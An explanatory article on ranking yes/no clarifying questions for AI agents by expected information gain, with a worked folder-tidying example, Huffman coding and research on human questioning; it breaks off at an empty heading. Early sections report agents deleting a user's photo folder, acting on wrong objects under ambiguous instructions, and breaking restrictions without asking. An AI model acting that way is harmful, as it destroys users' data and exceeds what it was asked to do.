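# How an AI agent can rank yes/no clarifying questions by expected information, and estimate the prior that ranks them

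## The problem of which question to ask first

An AI agent is a program, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as searching, editing documents, and moving or deleting files. People give it requests in ordinary language, which leaves a lot out. When a request could mean several things, the agent can act on the most likely reading or ask a clarifying question first. The person will put up with only a few questions, perhaps only one, so the choice of the first question matters a lot.

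Yes/no questions are the simplest case to study. A person can answer in one word, and the answer separates the things they might have meant into those still possible and those ruled out. The game twenty questions works the same way. Twenty questions that each halve the remaining possibilities can identify one object among 1,048,576.

### What a request leaves out

Suppose a person asks an agent to "tidy my project folder". Anthropic's announcement of *Cowork* (2026), an agent that works inside a folder on the user's own computer, gives sorting and renaming a downloads folder as a typical job. It also warns that the agent can delete local files if instructed to, and that there is always some chance it will misinterpret an instruction. A few weeks later, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov alleged that Cowork had deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos. According to the AI Incident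 Database's *Incident 1441* (2026), he had asked it to organise a desktop and delete temporary Office files, and Apple support later helped to recover the photos. A clarifying question might not have prevented this, since the request was fairly plain and the agent seems to have carried it out wrongly, but the incident gives an idea of what a user could lose if an agent wrongly takes "tidy" to include deleting files.

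*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on how often people leave out something that matters. It uses two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, which searches the literature and writes a long report. The analysis covers only conversations in which the researcher reworded a query after seeing the answer. In 176 of 203 cases (87 per cent), the final query contained information that the first one lacked, most often the scope of the question (a period, a place, a population). The share among all requests is surely lower, because the sample excludes everyone who was content with the first answer.

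The same team then removed such details from benchmark queries and tested three agents on them. The agents mostly showed no sign of noticing the gap. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. Their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so the failure is hard to spot when the person gets a well-sourced report on a somewhat different question.

A wrong guess does more harm when an agent can change things. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave coding agents 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting stale branches of a code repository, and varied only the wording of the instruction. When the instruction named a unique target, the agent did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9 per cent of the runs in which it acted. When the instruction used a phrase that fitted several objects, such as "the old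 one", that figure fell to 8.6 per cent, and in 75.1 per cent of those runs the agent acted on a wrong object. The agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared systems (64.0 per cent of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5 per cent). Newer models have overtaken the ones in this study, so the exact rates will be out of date.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran five models on 48 tasks, for a total of 20,160 runs, with parts of the instructions blurred or left out. When the instructions omitted the restrictions on what the agent could touch, the agents finished 77.5 per cent of the tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, and every finished run broke a restriction. The violations are partly a product of the design, because an agent cannot reliably obey a rule it has not been told. But the agents could have asked whether any restrictions applied,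 and they seldom did.

### Why not ask about everything

Answering questions takes effort, so the agent can't simply work through a checklist. A long run of questions may also make the answers less reliable. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. The rate must be high partly because most proposed actions are fine, and probably also because of fatigue, which Anthropic gave as a reason for reducing the prompts.

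Asking more questions does not reliably improve results either. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarification in software engineering, found that performance often levels off or drops as questions accumulate, partly because irrelevant answers clutter the material the agent works from. A model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

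The clearest evidence that the choice of question matters, separately from the number, comes from Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid some of the details, and had a small language model question a simulated user to get them back. The untrained model recovered 27.7 per cent of the hidden details. After training on which questions paid off, it recovered 78.2 per cent with the same number of questions. When neither version could ask anything, the two did about equally badly, so the training had improved the questioning and not the guessing. In a follow-up with 76 people, who could stop answering whenever they liked, the trained version produced better matches to the target image from fewer questions and in less time. (In the simulations its questions were also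 longer, by some 22 to 37 words each, so a count of questions flatters it a little.)

### How alignment researchers have posed the problem

AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want, has long involved asking people questions. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell start from the premise that human values are too complex to write down as rules. They propose that developers instead ask people many questions about which actions or outcomes are better, and train a system on the answers. They expected two difficulties that also apply to the folder. People are slow and expensive to ask compared with computers, and the form of a question affects the quality of the answer. People may answer a bare choice between two options less accurately than the same choice presented with a relevant argument.

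They also point out that a system that remains unsure can do nothing yet and gather more information. This doesn't work for a driver whose brakes have failed, but it works well for an untidy folder, which can wait. However, they had in mind training a system in advance by putting a great many questions to many people, while an agent handling a single request has one person to ask and only a handful of questions.

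Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on Arbital, a site of explanatory essays, comes closer to that case. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* deals with an advanced AI that carries out limited orders from people instead of pursuing long-term aims of its own. One advantage of such a system is that it can query its user before and during a task, if it recognises that the situation is ambiguous. Judging by the agents that Wen and colleagues tested, that is a significant condition. *Querying the AGI user*, a companion note, warns in its summary that checking with the user brings standard problems, such as deciding what to query first and avoiding manipulation of the user through the queries.

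In the comments below the essay, Paul Christiano suggested that an AI could consult the human only occasionally and otherwise predict what the human would have said. He thought that consulting a person on every significant decision would soon become impractical, and that an AI able to carry out instructions well would need to predict its user well anyway. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that can predict everything people want is probably much harder to build than one that does a modest job cautiously and checks large effects with its user. In the folder example, the two positions are closer than they sound, because an agent that can predict the answer to a question gains little by asking it and should save its few questions for the answers it cannot predict. To choose those questions, it needs some measure of how unsure it is.

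An assistance game models this situation as two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. Only the human knows what the reward depends on. *AssistanceZero* (2025) traces the idea to work by Fern and colleagues in 2014 and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in 2016, who used other names for it. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the assistant assigns a probability to each goal the human might have and updates these probabilities after every action it sees the human take.

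Because the assistant shares the human's reward, it has a reason to ask exactly when the answer would help it serve the human better. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to conversation. The user opens with a request, and at each turn the agent either asks or acts. The reward is the value of the final result to the user minus the burden of reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong actions. Asking too much and asking too little both reduce this reward.

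### Measuring what the agent does not know

Back to the folder. Suppose that "tidy my project folder" can mean one of four things, and that the agent gives each of them a probability:

| Meaning | What the person wants | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sort the files into subfolders | 1/2 |
| B | Rename the files | 1/4 |
| C | Delete duplicates | 1/8 |
| D | Delete old files | 1/8 |

A *meaning* is one of the things the person may want, and the agent tries to identify which one is right. We assume that exactly one of the four meanings is right, so their probabilities add up to 1. A real person might well want the files both sorted and renamed. We could add that as a fifth meaning, but it would require more arithmetic. For now, we take the probabilities as given.

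These four probabilities are the agent's *prior* over meanings, which is what it believes before it asks anything. After each answer, the agent uses Bayes' rule to revise the prior into the *posterior*. It multiplies the prior probability of each meaning by the probability that a person with that meaning would give this answer, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If people always answer correctly, the probability of the answer given each meaning is either 1 or 0, so the agent crosses out the meanings that the answer excludes and scales up the rest.

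Suppose the agent asks "Should I delete anything?" and the person says no. This rules out C and D. A and B stay in the same proportion, so their probabilities rise from 1/2 and 1/4 to 2/3 and 1/3. A yes would instead rule out A and B, leaving C and D with a probability of 1/2 each.

*Entropy* puts a number on the uncertainty in a set of probabilities. Its unit is the *bit*, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The idea is to count halvings. Singling out a possibility with probability 1/2 takes one halving of the field, one with probability 1/4 takes two, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. In general a possibility with probability p takes log₂(1/p) halvings, and entropy is the average of this number, with each possibility counted according to its probability:

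H = Σ p × log₂(1/p)

For the folder this comes to

H = 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

If all four meanings were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four possibilities. The agent's leaning towards A lowers it by a quarter of a bit before any question is asked. If the agent were certain of one meaning, the entropy would be 0. After the question about deleting, the entropy is 1 bit if the person said yes, because C and D are then equally likely, and about 0.92 bits if the person said no.

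The agent has five candidate questions for its opening move:

| Question | Left after a yes | Left after a no | Probability of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it A?" | A | B, C, D | 1/2 |
| "Is it B?" | B | A, C, D | 1/4 |
| "Is it C?" | C | A, B, D | 1/8 |
| "Is it D?" | D | A, B, C | 1/8 |
| "Should I delete anything?" | C, D | A, B | 1/4 |

In a real dialogue, the agent would name the action ("Do you want the files sorted into subfolders?"). The probability of a yes is the sum of the probabilities of the meanings that lead to a yes. There are seven ways to divide four meanings into two groups, and the list covers five. The other two would pair A with C or A with D, and it is hard to think of a natural question that does either.

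The second and last questions each have a 1/4 chance of a yes. After a yes to "Is it B?" the agent knows what to do, but after a yes to "Should I delete anything?" it still has to find out which files to delete, and it shouldn't guess.

### Two things that "prior" can mean

So far, "prior" has meant a prior over meanings, which assigns a probability to each of the four things the person may want. Before the dialogue starts, a *prior over questions* assigns each candidate question a probability of being the one to ask. The folder example has five candidate questions, and their probabilities also add up to 1.

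The 1/2 beside A is the probability that the person wants the files sorted, and so also the probability of a yes to "Is it A?". It is not the probability that "Is it A?" is the right question to ask first. The two are easy to confuse because four of the five questions correspond to a single meaning each. An agent could think sorting is by far the most likely meaning and still do better to ask about deleting first, for instance because a wrong deletion is much harder to undo than a wrong subfolder.

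An agent can compute a prior over questions from its prior over meanings. For each question, it calculates the probability of each answer and the posterior that answer would leave. It uses these to score the question, for example by expected information gain, which is the average reduction in entropy. It then converts the scores into probabilities, either by assigning all the probability to the top question or by dividing it in proportion to the scores. The prior over questions therefore depends on the scoring rule and the conversion method as well as the prior over meanings.

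Knowing which question an agent prefers to ask first is not enough to work out its prior. An agent that assigns the four meanings probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 and another that assigns them 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6 may both favour "Is it A?" as the opening question.

Working systems use both kinds of prior. The agent of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues uses the first kind. A language model proposes a few hypotheses about what the user wants and weights each one, and the agent judges possible questions by simulating answers to them under those hypotheses. The assistant that Pranav M R and colleagues trained has no explicit list of meanings. Training changed how likely the model is to ask each question after a given request, which amounts to learning a prior over questions directly. This is appealing when there are too many meanings to list. The folder example has four meanings, whereas the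 building tasks in *AssistanceZero* allow roughly 10⁴⁰⁰ different goals.

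## Scoring a yes/no question by the information it yields

An agent can score a yes/no question by its *expected information gain*, which is the average drop in entropy over both answers, weighted by their probabilities. It uses an average because it has to choose the question before it hears the answer, and a yes and a no usually leave different amounts of uncertainty.

D. V. Lindley introduced expected information gain in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) as a way to compare scientific experiments. He applied entropy, from Claude Shannon's work on communication, to a prior over whatever the experiment is meant to reveal. A clarifying question is a small experiment, with the wording as its design and the answer as its outcome. In *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023), a review of the field that grew out of Lindley's work, Rainforth, Foster and colleagues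 call expected information gain the most commonly used objective and typically the best-performing one. Lindley was concerned with experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. An agent about to rearrange someone's files has to decide what to do, and a question can score well on this measure without helping it decide.

### Two ways to calculate the gain

The first way follows the definition. Take the entropy of the prior and subtract the entropy the agent expects to have left:

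gain = H(meaning) − [P(yes) × H(meaning after a yes) + P(no) × H(meaning after a no)]

For "Should I delete anything?", this comes to 1.75 − (1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0.918) = 0.811 bits.

The second way starts from the answer. Take the agent's uncertainty about what the person will say, and subtract the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the agent already knew the meaning:

gain = H(answer) − Σ P(m) × H(answer if the meaning is m)

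The sum runs over the meanings m. To see why the two formulas agree, think of the agent's total uncertainty about the meaning and the answer together. The agent could learn the meaning first and then the answer, or the answer first and then the meaning. It ends up knowing the same things, so the total is the same:

H(meaning) + expected H(answer once the meaning is known) = H(answer) + expected H(meaning once the answer is known)

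Moving one term from each side of the equation to the other gives the two formulas. Both equal the mutual information between meaning and answer. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) points out that mutual information is symmetric, but that the two orderings have different interpretations.

The second formula is usually easier for yes/no questions, because there are only two answers, even though there may be many meanings. For each meaning, the agent needs only the probability that a person who meant it would say yes. According to Rainforth and colleagues, computation becomes seriously difficult when an experiment has very many possible outcomes, because a program can no longer go through them one by one and has to estimate an average inside another average.

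If people always answer correctly and each meaning settles the answer, then an agent that knew the meaning would also know the answer. The second term is then zero, and the gain is just the entropy of the yes/no split. Writing p for the probability of a yes,

gain = p × log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1/(1 − p))

The expected information peaks at 1 bit when p = 1/2, so no yes/no question can be expected to do better than an even split. The curve is quite flat near the peak. A 40–60 split still yields 0.971 bits and a 30–70 split 0.881, so the agent loses little if its probabilities are somewhat off or if no natural question divides the meanings evenly. The gain falls quickly as p nears 0 or 1, and a question with a 1 per cent chance of a yes yields only 0.081 bits.

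The second term matters when a person could answer either way whatever they meant. Suppose the agent asks "Are you in a hurry?" and people are equally likely to say yes or no whether they want sorting, renaming or deleting. The answer has one bit of entropy, but all of it would remain if the agent knew what the person meant, so the gain is zero. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025) give a similar example in *BED-LLM*, from a game of guessing a famous person. "Is this person European?" has an answer entropy of 0.97 bits, of which 0.17 would remain once the questioner knew who the person was, for a gain of 0.80. Asking whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal has an answer entropy of 0.89 bits, but 0.88 would remain, because knowing who someone is rarely reveals which they prefer. The second term also accounts for mistaken answers.

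### Scoring the five questions

In the folder example, the meaning determines the answer to each question, so each question's expected information gain can be calculated from the probability of a yes. The table also shows how much entropy a yes and a no would each remove.

| Question | Probability of a yes | Bits a yes removes | Bits a no removes | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
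| "Is it A?" | 1/2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| "Is it B?" | 1/4 | 1.75 | 0.498 | 0.811 |
| "Is it C?" | 1/8 | 1.75 | 0.371 | 0.544 |
| "Is it D?" | 1/8 | 1.75 | 0.371 | 0.544 |
| "Should I delete anything?" | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.832 | 0.811 |

"Is it A?" ranks first, with the maximum of 1 bit. "Is it B?" and the deletion question tie for second. Only a yes to "Is it B?" settles the meaning, but the deletion question makes up for this by leaving less uncertainty after a no. A no to "Is it B?" leaves three meanings, with 1.252 bits of entropy between them, while a no to the deletion question leaves only sorting and renaming, with 0.918 bits.

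### What a yes is worth

A question's score should account for both possible answers and how likely each one is. A yes to any "Is it X?" question leaves one meaning and so removes all 1.75 bits of uncertainty. If only the yes counted, all four questions would score equally, and a question about a meaning with a one-in-a-million chance would also look excellent. *Do People Ask Good Questions?* (Rothe, Lake and Gureckis, 2018) gives the example of lost car keys. If the kitchen is an unlikely place for them, a yes to "Are my car keys in the kitchen?" would settle a great deal, but the answer will probably be no, and a no changes very little.

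So the size of a yes cannot rank questions until it is multiplied by the chance of getting one. The product is the *yes-weighted score*:

yes-weighted score = P(yes) × (entropy a yes removes)

| Question | Expected information gain | Yes-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| "Is it A?" | 1 | 0.875 |
| "Is it B?" | 0.811 | 0.4375 |
| "Is it C?" | 0.544 | 0.219 |
| "Is it D?" | 0.544 | 0.219 |
| "Should I delete anything?" | 0.811 | 0.188 |

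The four "Is it X?" questions keep their order, but the deletion question drops from joint second to last. Expected information gain is the sum of the yes-weighted score and the same product for a no. For the deletion question, the yes contributes 0.188 bits and the no contributes 3/4 × 0.832 = 0.624 bits, so the yes-weighted score leaves out more than three quarters of the total.

The yes-weighted score also depends on how the question is worded. "Do you want to keep every file?" divides the meanings exactly as the deletion question does, with yes and no swapped, so the expected information gain is still 0.811 bits. But the yes-weighted score rises from 0.188 to 0.624, which would put the reworded question in second place. This is a defect in the score, because a correct answer to either question gives the agent the same information.

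The two rankings agree when every question names a single meaning and no meaning has a probability above 1/2. A yes then removes all of the prior entropy, so the yes-weighted score is proportional to the probability of the meaning. The entropy of the yes/no split also rises with that probability until the probability reaches 1/2. Both scores therefore rank the question about the most likely meaning first.

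When one meaning has a probability above 1/2, asking about it still ranks first, because the other meanings share the remaining probability and asking about any one of them can't give a more even split. With only two meanings, "Is it A?" and "Is it B?" are the same question reversed, so they tie on expected information gain, although the yes-weighted score is higher for the more likely meaning. The yes-weighted score becomes a problem when the list includes questions that cover several meanings, as the deletion question does. An agent that turns yes-weighted scores into a prior over questions would then give too little probability to questions whose information comes mostly from a "no" answer.

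### Surprise and entropy

The word "information" can also mean an answer's *surprise*, which is log₂(1/P), or −log₂ P, where P is the probability the agent assigned to that answer beforehand. Surprise is easy to confuse with the entropy the answer removes, since both are measured in bits.

A yes to "Is it A?" has 1 bit of surprise and a yes to "Is it C?" has 3 bits, but each removes 1.75 bits of entropy. A yes to "Should I delete anything?" has 2 bits of surprise but removes only 0.75 bits of entropy. Surprise depends on how unlikely the answer was, while the entropy removed depends on how spread out the probabilities are before and after the answer.

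When the user's meaning determines the answer, surprise also measures how far the answer moves the agent's probabilities, a distance called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A yes to the deletion question moves them a long way because it rules out sorting, which the agent had considered the most likely meaning. But the agent's entropy does not fall by much, because the agent is still unsure which of two ways of deleting files the user means.

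The two measures agree when averaged over both answers. For the deletion question, a yes has probability 1/4 and a surprise of 2 bits, and a no has probability 3/4 and a surprise of 0.415 bits. The average is 1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × 0.415 = 0.811 bits, the same as the expected information gain. This is why textbooks can define the gain as either the expected fall in entropy or the expected movement of the probabilities. The measures no longer agree if the agent counts only the yes. Multiplying the surprise of a yes by its probability gives another score, which is half a bit for "Is it A?", "Is it B?" and the deletion question.

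A yes can raise the entropy. Suppose the agent gives meaning A a probability of 0.9 and ten other meanings 0.01 each, for an entropy of 0.80 bits. It asks "Is it something other than A?" and the person says yes. Ten equally likely meanings remain, with an entropy of 3.32 bits, so the answer has added 2.52 bits. The surprise of the yes is also 3.32 bits, but only because the yes had a one-in-ten chance and happened to leave ten equally likely meanings.

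The entropy should rise here, because the agent was confident but mistaken and is now uncertain. If A meant sorting, the answer has stopped the agent from sorting files that the person wanted left as they were. The question still has a positive expected gain of 0.469 bits, because nine times out of ten the answer is no, which removes all 0.80 bits of entropy. Its yes-weighted score, however, is −0.25. The reversed question, "Is it A?", has the same expected gain but a yes-weighted score of 0.72. This score is higher than the expected gain because it leaves out the chance that a no will raise the entropy.

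In some other kinds of experiment, an agent would not need to average over the possible results. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) describes a standard model of measurement in which the readings depend linearly on the unknown quantities, and both the prior and the measurement errors follow a bell curve. The reading shifts the best estimate, but the remaining spread around that estimate is the same whatever the reading. This is true of a yes/no question only when its two answers happen to leave equal entropy.

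### Why people look for a yes

People who test an idea prefer questions whose answer will be yes if the idea is right. Psychologists call this the positive test strategy. It yields more information under some conditions, though many once took it for a bias.

Much of the debate concerns a puzzle that Peter Wason devised in the 1960s. Participants see four cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule, so the logical choice is A and 7. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) cites an early tally in which 4 per cent of people chose those two cards and 46 per cent chose A and 2.

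Oaksford and Chater suggested that people choose the cards with the highest expected information gain. They compared the rule with the alternative that letters and numbers are unrelated. They also assumed that, out of everyday habit, people treat the things a rule mentions as rare.

Their example, the rule that eating tripe makes people sick, shows why rarity matters. Suppose one person in ten has eaten tripe, and one in ten of those who haven't feels sick anyway. If the rule is false, one in ten of the tripe eaters feels sick too. An investigator who thinks the rule is as likely to be true as false could ask a sick person "Have you eaten tripe?" The chance of a yes is 53 per cent if the rule is true and 10 per cent if it is false, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits. The investigator could instead ask someone who feels well the same question. A yes would refute the rule, but its chance is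 zero if the rule is true and only 10 per cent if it is false, so the expected gain is 0.05 bits. Asking a tripe eater "Do you feel sick?" has a much higher expected gain than either, 0.76 bits.

When Oaksford and Chater averaged over a range of such rare cases, the expected gains were 0.76 bits for the A card, 0.20 for the 2, 0.09 for the 7 and 0 for the K. Across 34 versions of the task with 845 participants, people turned over the cards in the same order of preference, at 89, 62, 25 and 16 per cent of the time. The match depends heavily on assuming that vowels and even numbers are rare. If they are common enough, the 7 becomes more informative than the 2, and people's choices look like a mistake again. *Optimal data selection*, a later review of the model and its critics, concludes that some version of the model still gives the best account of the task.

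Navarro and Perfors studied a situation closer to clarifying questions in *Hypothesis generation, sparse categories, and the positive test strategy* (2011). One player thinks of a rule, for example about numbers, and the other tries to find it by asking whether particular numbers fit. If the questioner has a full list of equally likely rules, the best number to ask about is one that fits half of them. Asking about a number that fits 1 per cent of the rules has a 1 per cent chance of eliminating almost all of them and a 99 per cent chance of eliminating almost none. The questioner has no reason to prefer a yes. An even split is still best if a few of the answers are wrong.

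But people can keep only a few rules in mind at a time. Suppose there are 100 possible rules and each fits one number in ten. A number picked at random will fit about 10 of the rules, so the answer will usually be no, and the expected gain is about 0.47 bits. If the questioner has five rules in mind and picks a number that fits all five, it will probably fit nine or ten of the other 95 as well. That raises the chance of a yes to about 14 or 15 per cent and the gain to about 0.6 bits. Looking for a yes helps because it brings the split closer to even. Once the questioner has eliminated enough rules to keep all the remaining ones in mind, this advantage disappears and halving the list is the best strategy again.

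With four listed meanings, the agent tidying a folder can aim directly for an even split. An agent that has thought of only a few of the things the person may want is more like Navarro and Perfors's questioner. This could easily happen, since Choudhury and colleagues found that language models tend to put far too much confidence in a few hypotheses. However, Navarro and Perfors assume that the rules a person has in mind are a roughly random sample of the plausible ones. The hypotheses a language model favours probably aren't, so their result gives the agent only a weak reason to prefer questions it expects to be answered yes.

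### How well people produce and judge questions

Expected information gain can rank questions only after someone has written them. Rothe and colleagues found that people are much better at ranking questions than at producing them. They used a version of Battleship in which three ships are hidden on a 36-square grid, with about 1.6 million possible arrangements. Forty participants saw 18 partly uncovered boards and typed one question about each. The researchers translated each of the 605 usable questions into a small program, so that a computer could work out the question's answer for every possible arrangement and use those answers to calculate its expected information gain.

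Most questions were reasonable, and only 3 per cent asked for something the board already showed. People also adapted their questions to the board, but they seldom came up with the best ones. On every board, the most common level of quality was well below the maximum, and how often people asked a question correlated only weakly with how informative it was (0.16 on average). Almost a third of the questions asked how many squares long a particular ship was. Few people asked where the top left part of a ship was, which reveals its position and possibly something about its length and direction. Such questions can yield several bits because they have more than two possible answers.

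In a second experiment, 45 new participants ranked six of these questions for each board, and their average rankings had a correlation of 0.89 with expected information gain. The correlation was 0.87 in a third experiment, where 41 participants received the answer to their chosen question and could earn money by using it to fill in the board. These correlations probably overstate people's ability somewhat, because the researchers picked each set of six to differ widely in quality and popularity, and averaging over participants smooths out individual mistakes. Still, the contrast between ranking questions and coming up with them is real, since how often people in the first experiment came up with these same questions was not correlated with the questions' quality.

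Rothe and colleagues also tested *expected savings*, a measure of how many fewer squares a player would colour wrongly after hearing the answer. It differs from expected information gain when an answer is informative but of little use. For example, learning the length of the red ship rules out many arrangements but hardly helps a player who has no idea where the ship is. Expected savings predicted individual choices better for 36 of the 45 participants in the second experiment and 30 of the 41 in the third. An earlier study of a similar game had found the opposite. Rothe and colleagues suspect that the difference shows up more clearly when people can ask any question instead of only uncovering squares.

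### Using the score in a working system

*Open-domain clarification question generation without question examples* (White, Poesia and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system that chooses yes/no clarifying questions in this way. The system plays twenty questions with pictures, trying to identify which of ten pictures a person has in mind. It runs each picture through a captioning model, breaks the captions into phrases, and turns the phrases into questions of the form "Are there ...?" For each question, a second model predicts how likely a yes would be for each picture. The system asks the question with the highest expected information gain, updates the probability of each picture by Bayes' rule, and repeats.

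In simulated games, choosing questions by expected information gain beat choosing at random from the same questions. It also beat a version that asked about whole captions, which amounts to checking one picture at a time. With ten equally likely pictures, a question that fits only one has an expected gain of 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question that splits them evenly.

Questions that divide real photographs evenly are often hard to find. Ten equally likely pictures have an entropy of 3.32 bits, and a question that split them in half would leave 2.32. After one question about a random set of photographs, the program still had 2.80 bits left, a gain of only about half a bit. When White and colleagues chose the ten pictures so that five showed one kind of thing and five another, 2.60 bits remained. Better scoring cannot remove this limit, because it comes from the questions that people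 can naturally ask and answer.

The program also worked with 40 human partners over two experiments. Starting from a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly, it found the right picture in 75.5 per cent of games, after an average of 6.4 questions. In a harder version, closer to a request followed by clarification, the person first described one of 25 pictures. The program could identify the picture from the description alone in 58.5 per cent of games, and this rose to 75.0 per cent after an average of 7.2 further questions. These games did not compare the program's questions with randomly chosen ones, so they show that the questions helped people and the program understand each other, but the evidence for the scoring rule comes from the simulations.

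More recent systems use large language models to write the questions. In the system of Choudhury and colleagues, a language model lists possible answers and discards any that contradict what the person has already said. The model then proposes questions that divide the list roughly evenly, and the system asks the one with the highest expected information gain. In games of twenty questions, this raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over telling the model to ask good questions. Some of the improvement comes from keeping the list consistent with earlier replies rather than from scoring the questions.

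A language model that writes several questions at once may produce near-copies of the same one, which leaves scoring with little to distinguish. *CLAIM* (2026), a system for clarifying open-ended requests, has the model label each question with the kind of missing information it would provide, and instructs the model not to repeat a kind. CLAIM then chooses among the questions by how much uncertainty they would remove. In the folder example, a rule like this could stop the model from filling its list with different ways of asking about deletion.

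## Putting questions in order

An agent can use a score such as expected information gain to choose a single question. To plan a whole dialogue, it needs a *questioning policy*, a rule that maps every history of answers to either the next question or the decision to stop and act. The simplest policy is a fixed list of questions, which the agent always asks in the same order until it knows what the person wants. A tree is more flexible because each answer can lead to a different follow-up.

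Suppose the agent tidying the folder first asks, "Should I delete anything?" If the person says yes, it should ask whether they mean the duplicates. If they say no, it should ask whether to sort the files. Two questions are always enough to identify what the person wants. A fixed list could match this only if its second question were useful after either answer, but that question would have to group sorting with one of the two kinds of deletion, which no natural question does.

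### Asking about one meaning at a time

If the agent can only ask "Is it X?", a tree of questions has no advantage over a list, because a yes ends the dialogue and only a no needs a follow-up. The agent only has to choose the order, and the best order is from most to least probable.

To prove this, call the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ in the order in which the agent asks. The first meaning takes one question to find, the second takes two, and so on. The last needs no question of its own, because after n − 1 noes only one meaning is left. So

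expected number of questions = 1 × p₁ + 2 × p₂ + … + (n − 1) × pₙ₋₁ + (n − 1) × pₙ

If two neighbours on the list, in places i and i + 1, have probabilities a and b, they contribute i × a + (i + 1) × b to the sum. Swapping them changes this to i × b + (i + 1) × a, which is lower by b − a, and doesn't affect the other meanings. The swap therefore shortens the average dialogue whenever the less likely of the two came first. The exception is the last two places, which both take n − 1 questions, so their order makes no difference. Any list that isn't in descending order has neighbours in the wrong order. Swapping such pairs one after another eventually sorts the list and never raises the expected number of questions, so no order can beat the descending one.

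In the folder example, the agent asks about sorting, then renaming, then duplicates. The expected number of questions is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75, which equals the entropy in bits because each question splits the remaining probability in half and so yields a full bit. If the agent asks about renaming before sorting, the average rises to 2, the same as when it asks about deletion first.

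Asking about one meaning at a time is inefficient when there are many meanings and none is much more likely than the others. With 16 equally likely meanings, the order doesn't matter, and the agent needs 135/16, or about 8.4, questions on average. It needs only 4 if each question rules out half of the remaining meanings. With 1,000 equally likely meanings, it needs about 500 questions on average if it asks about one meaning at a time, and about 10 if it halves them.

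### Huffman's tree

If the agent may ask about any group of meanings, a method that David Huffman published in 1952 finds the tree that needs the fewest questions on average. Huffman was looking for the shortest way to encode text, which is the same problem. If 1 stands for yes and 0 for no, the string of answers that leads to a meaning is its codeword.

The method builds the tree from the last question to the first. It pairs the two least likely meanings and makes telling them apart the last question on their branch. It then treats the pair as a single meaning, with the two probabilities added together, and repeats until everything is in one group. The final merger gives the first question. Each merger stands for a question the agent asks whenever the user's meaning is in the merged group, so the expected number of questions is the sum of the merged groups' probabilities. For the folder,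 the two kinds of deletion merge into a group of 1/4, adding renaming makes 1/2, and adding sorting makes 1. The sum is 1.75, and the tree again asks about the meanings in descending order of probability.

The proof that no tree does better also relies on swapping. Moving the two least likely meanings side by side at the deepest level of a best tree cannot raise the average number of questions, so some best tree has them there. Merging them leaves the same problem with one fewer meaning and lowers the average by their combined probability, whatever the rest of the tree looks like. Splitting the merged meaning in a best tree for the smaller problem therefore gives a best tree for the larger one.

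Dagan, Filmus and colleagues (2016) state the classical bounds in *Twenty (simple) questions*. The average number of questions in Huffman's tree is at least the entropy and less than the entropy plus one. The lower bound holds because a yes/no answer carries at most one bit. For the upper bound, each meaning of probability p can be given a branch of log₂(1/p) questions, rounded up. A tree with these branches always exists, and rounding adds less than one question to each branch.

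An agent sometimes needs almost one more question than the entropy in bits. If one meaning has a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01, the entropy is only 0.081 bits, but the agent must still ask one whole question to be certain which is meant.

### How the most even split can lose

A *greedy policy* always asks the question with the highest current score, without looking further ahead. If answers are reliable and the score is expected information gain, it picks the question that splits the remaining probability most evenly. This gives the best tree in the folder example, but not in every case.

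If five meanings have weights 15, 7, 6, 6 and 5, totaling 39, the most even split separates 15 and 5 from 7, 6 and 6, or 20 against 19. The agent then has to separate 15 from 5, or 7 from the two sixes and then the sixes from each other. Adding the weights of the groups being split gives 39 + 20 + 19 + 12 = 90, so the average is 90/39, or 2.31 questions. Huffman's method merges 5 with 6, then the other 6 with 7, then those two pairs, and adds the 15 last. The merged weights sum to 11 + 13 + 24 + 39 = 87, for an average of 2.23 questions.

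The Huffman policy's first question, whether the most likely meaning is the right one, yields 0.961 bits, compared with 0.9995 for the greedy policy's. But both policies continue until the meaning is identified, so both must collect the full entropy of 2.19 bits, and they differ only in how many questions that takes. The greedy policy's first question often leaves a lopsided choice, 15 to 5, and the question that settles it yields only 0.81 bits. After the Huffman policy's first question, every later question yields more than 0.99 bits.

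The greedy agent asks an average of 3/39 of a question more per dialogue here, or one extra question in every 13 dialogues, which few people would notice. The loss can be much larger when the agent can't ask about every group.

### Choosing from a limited set of questions

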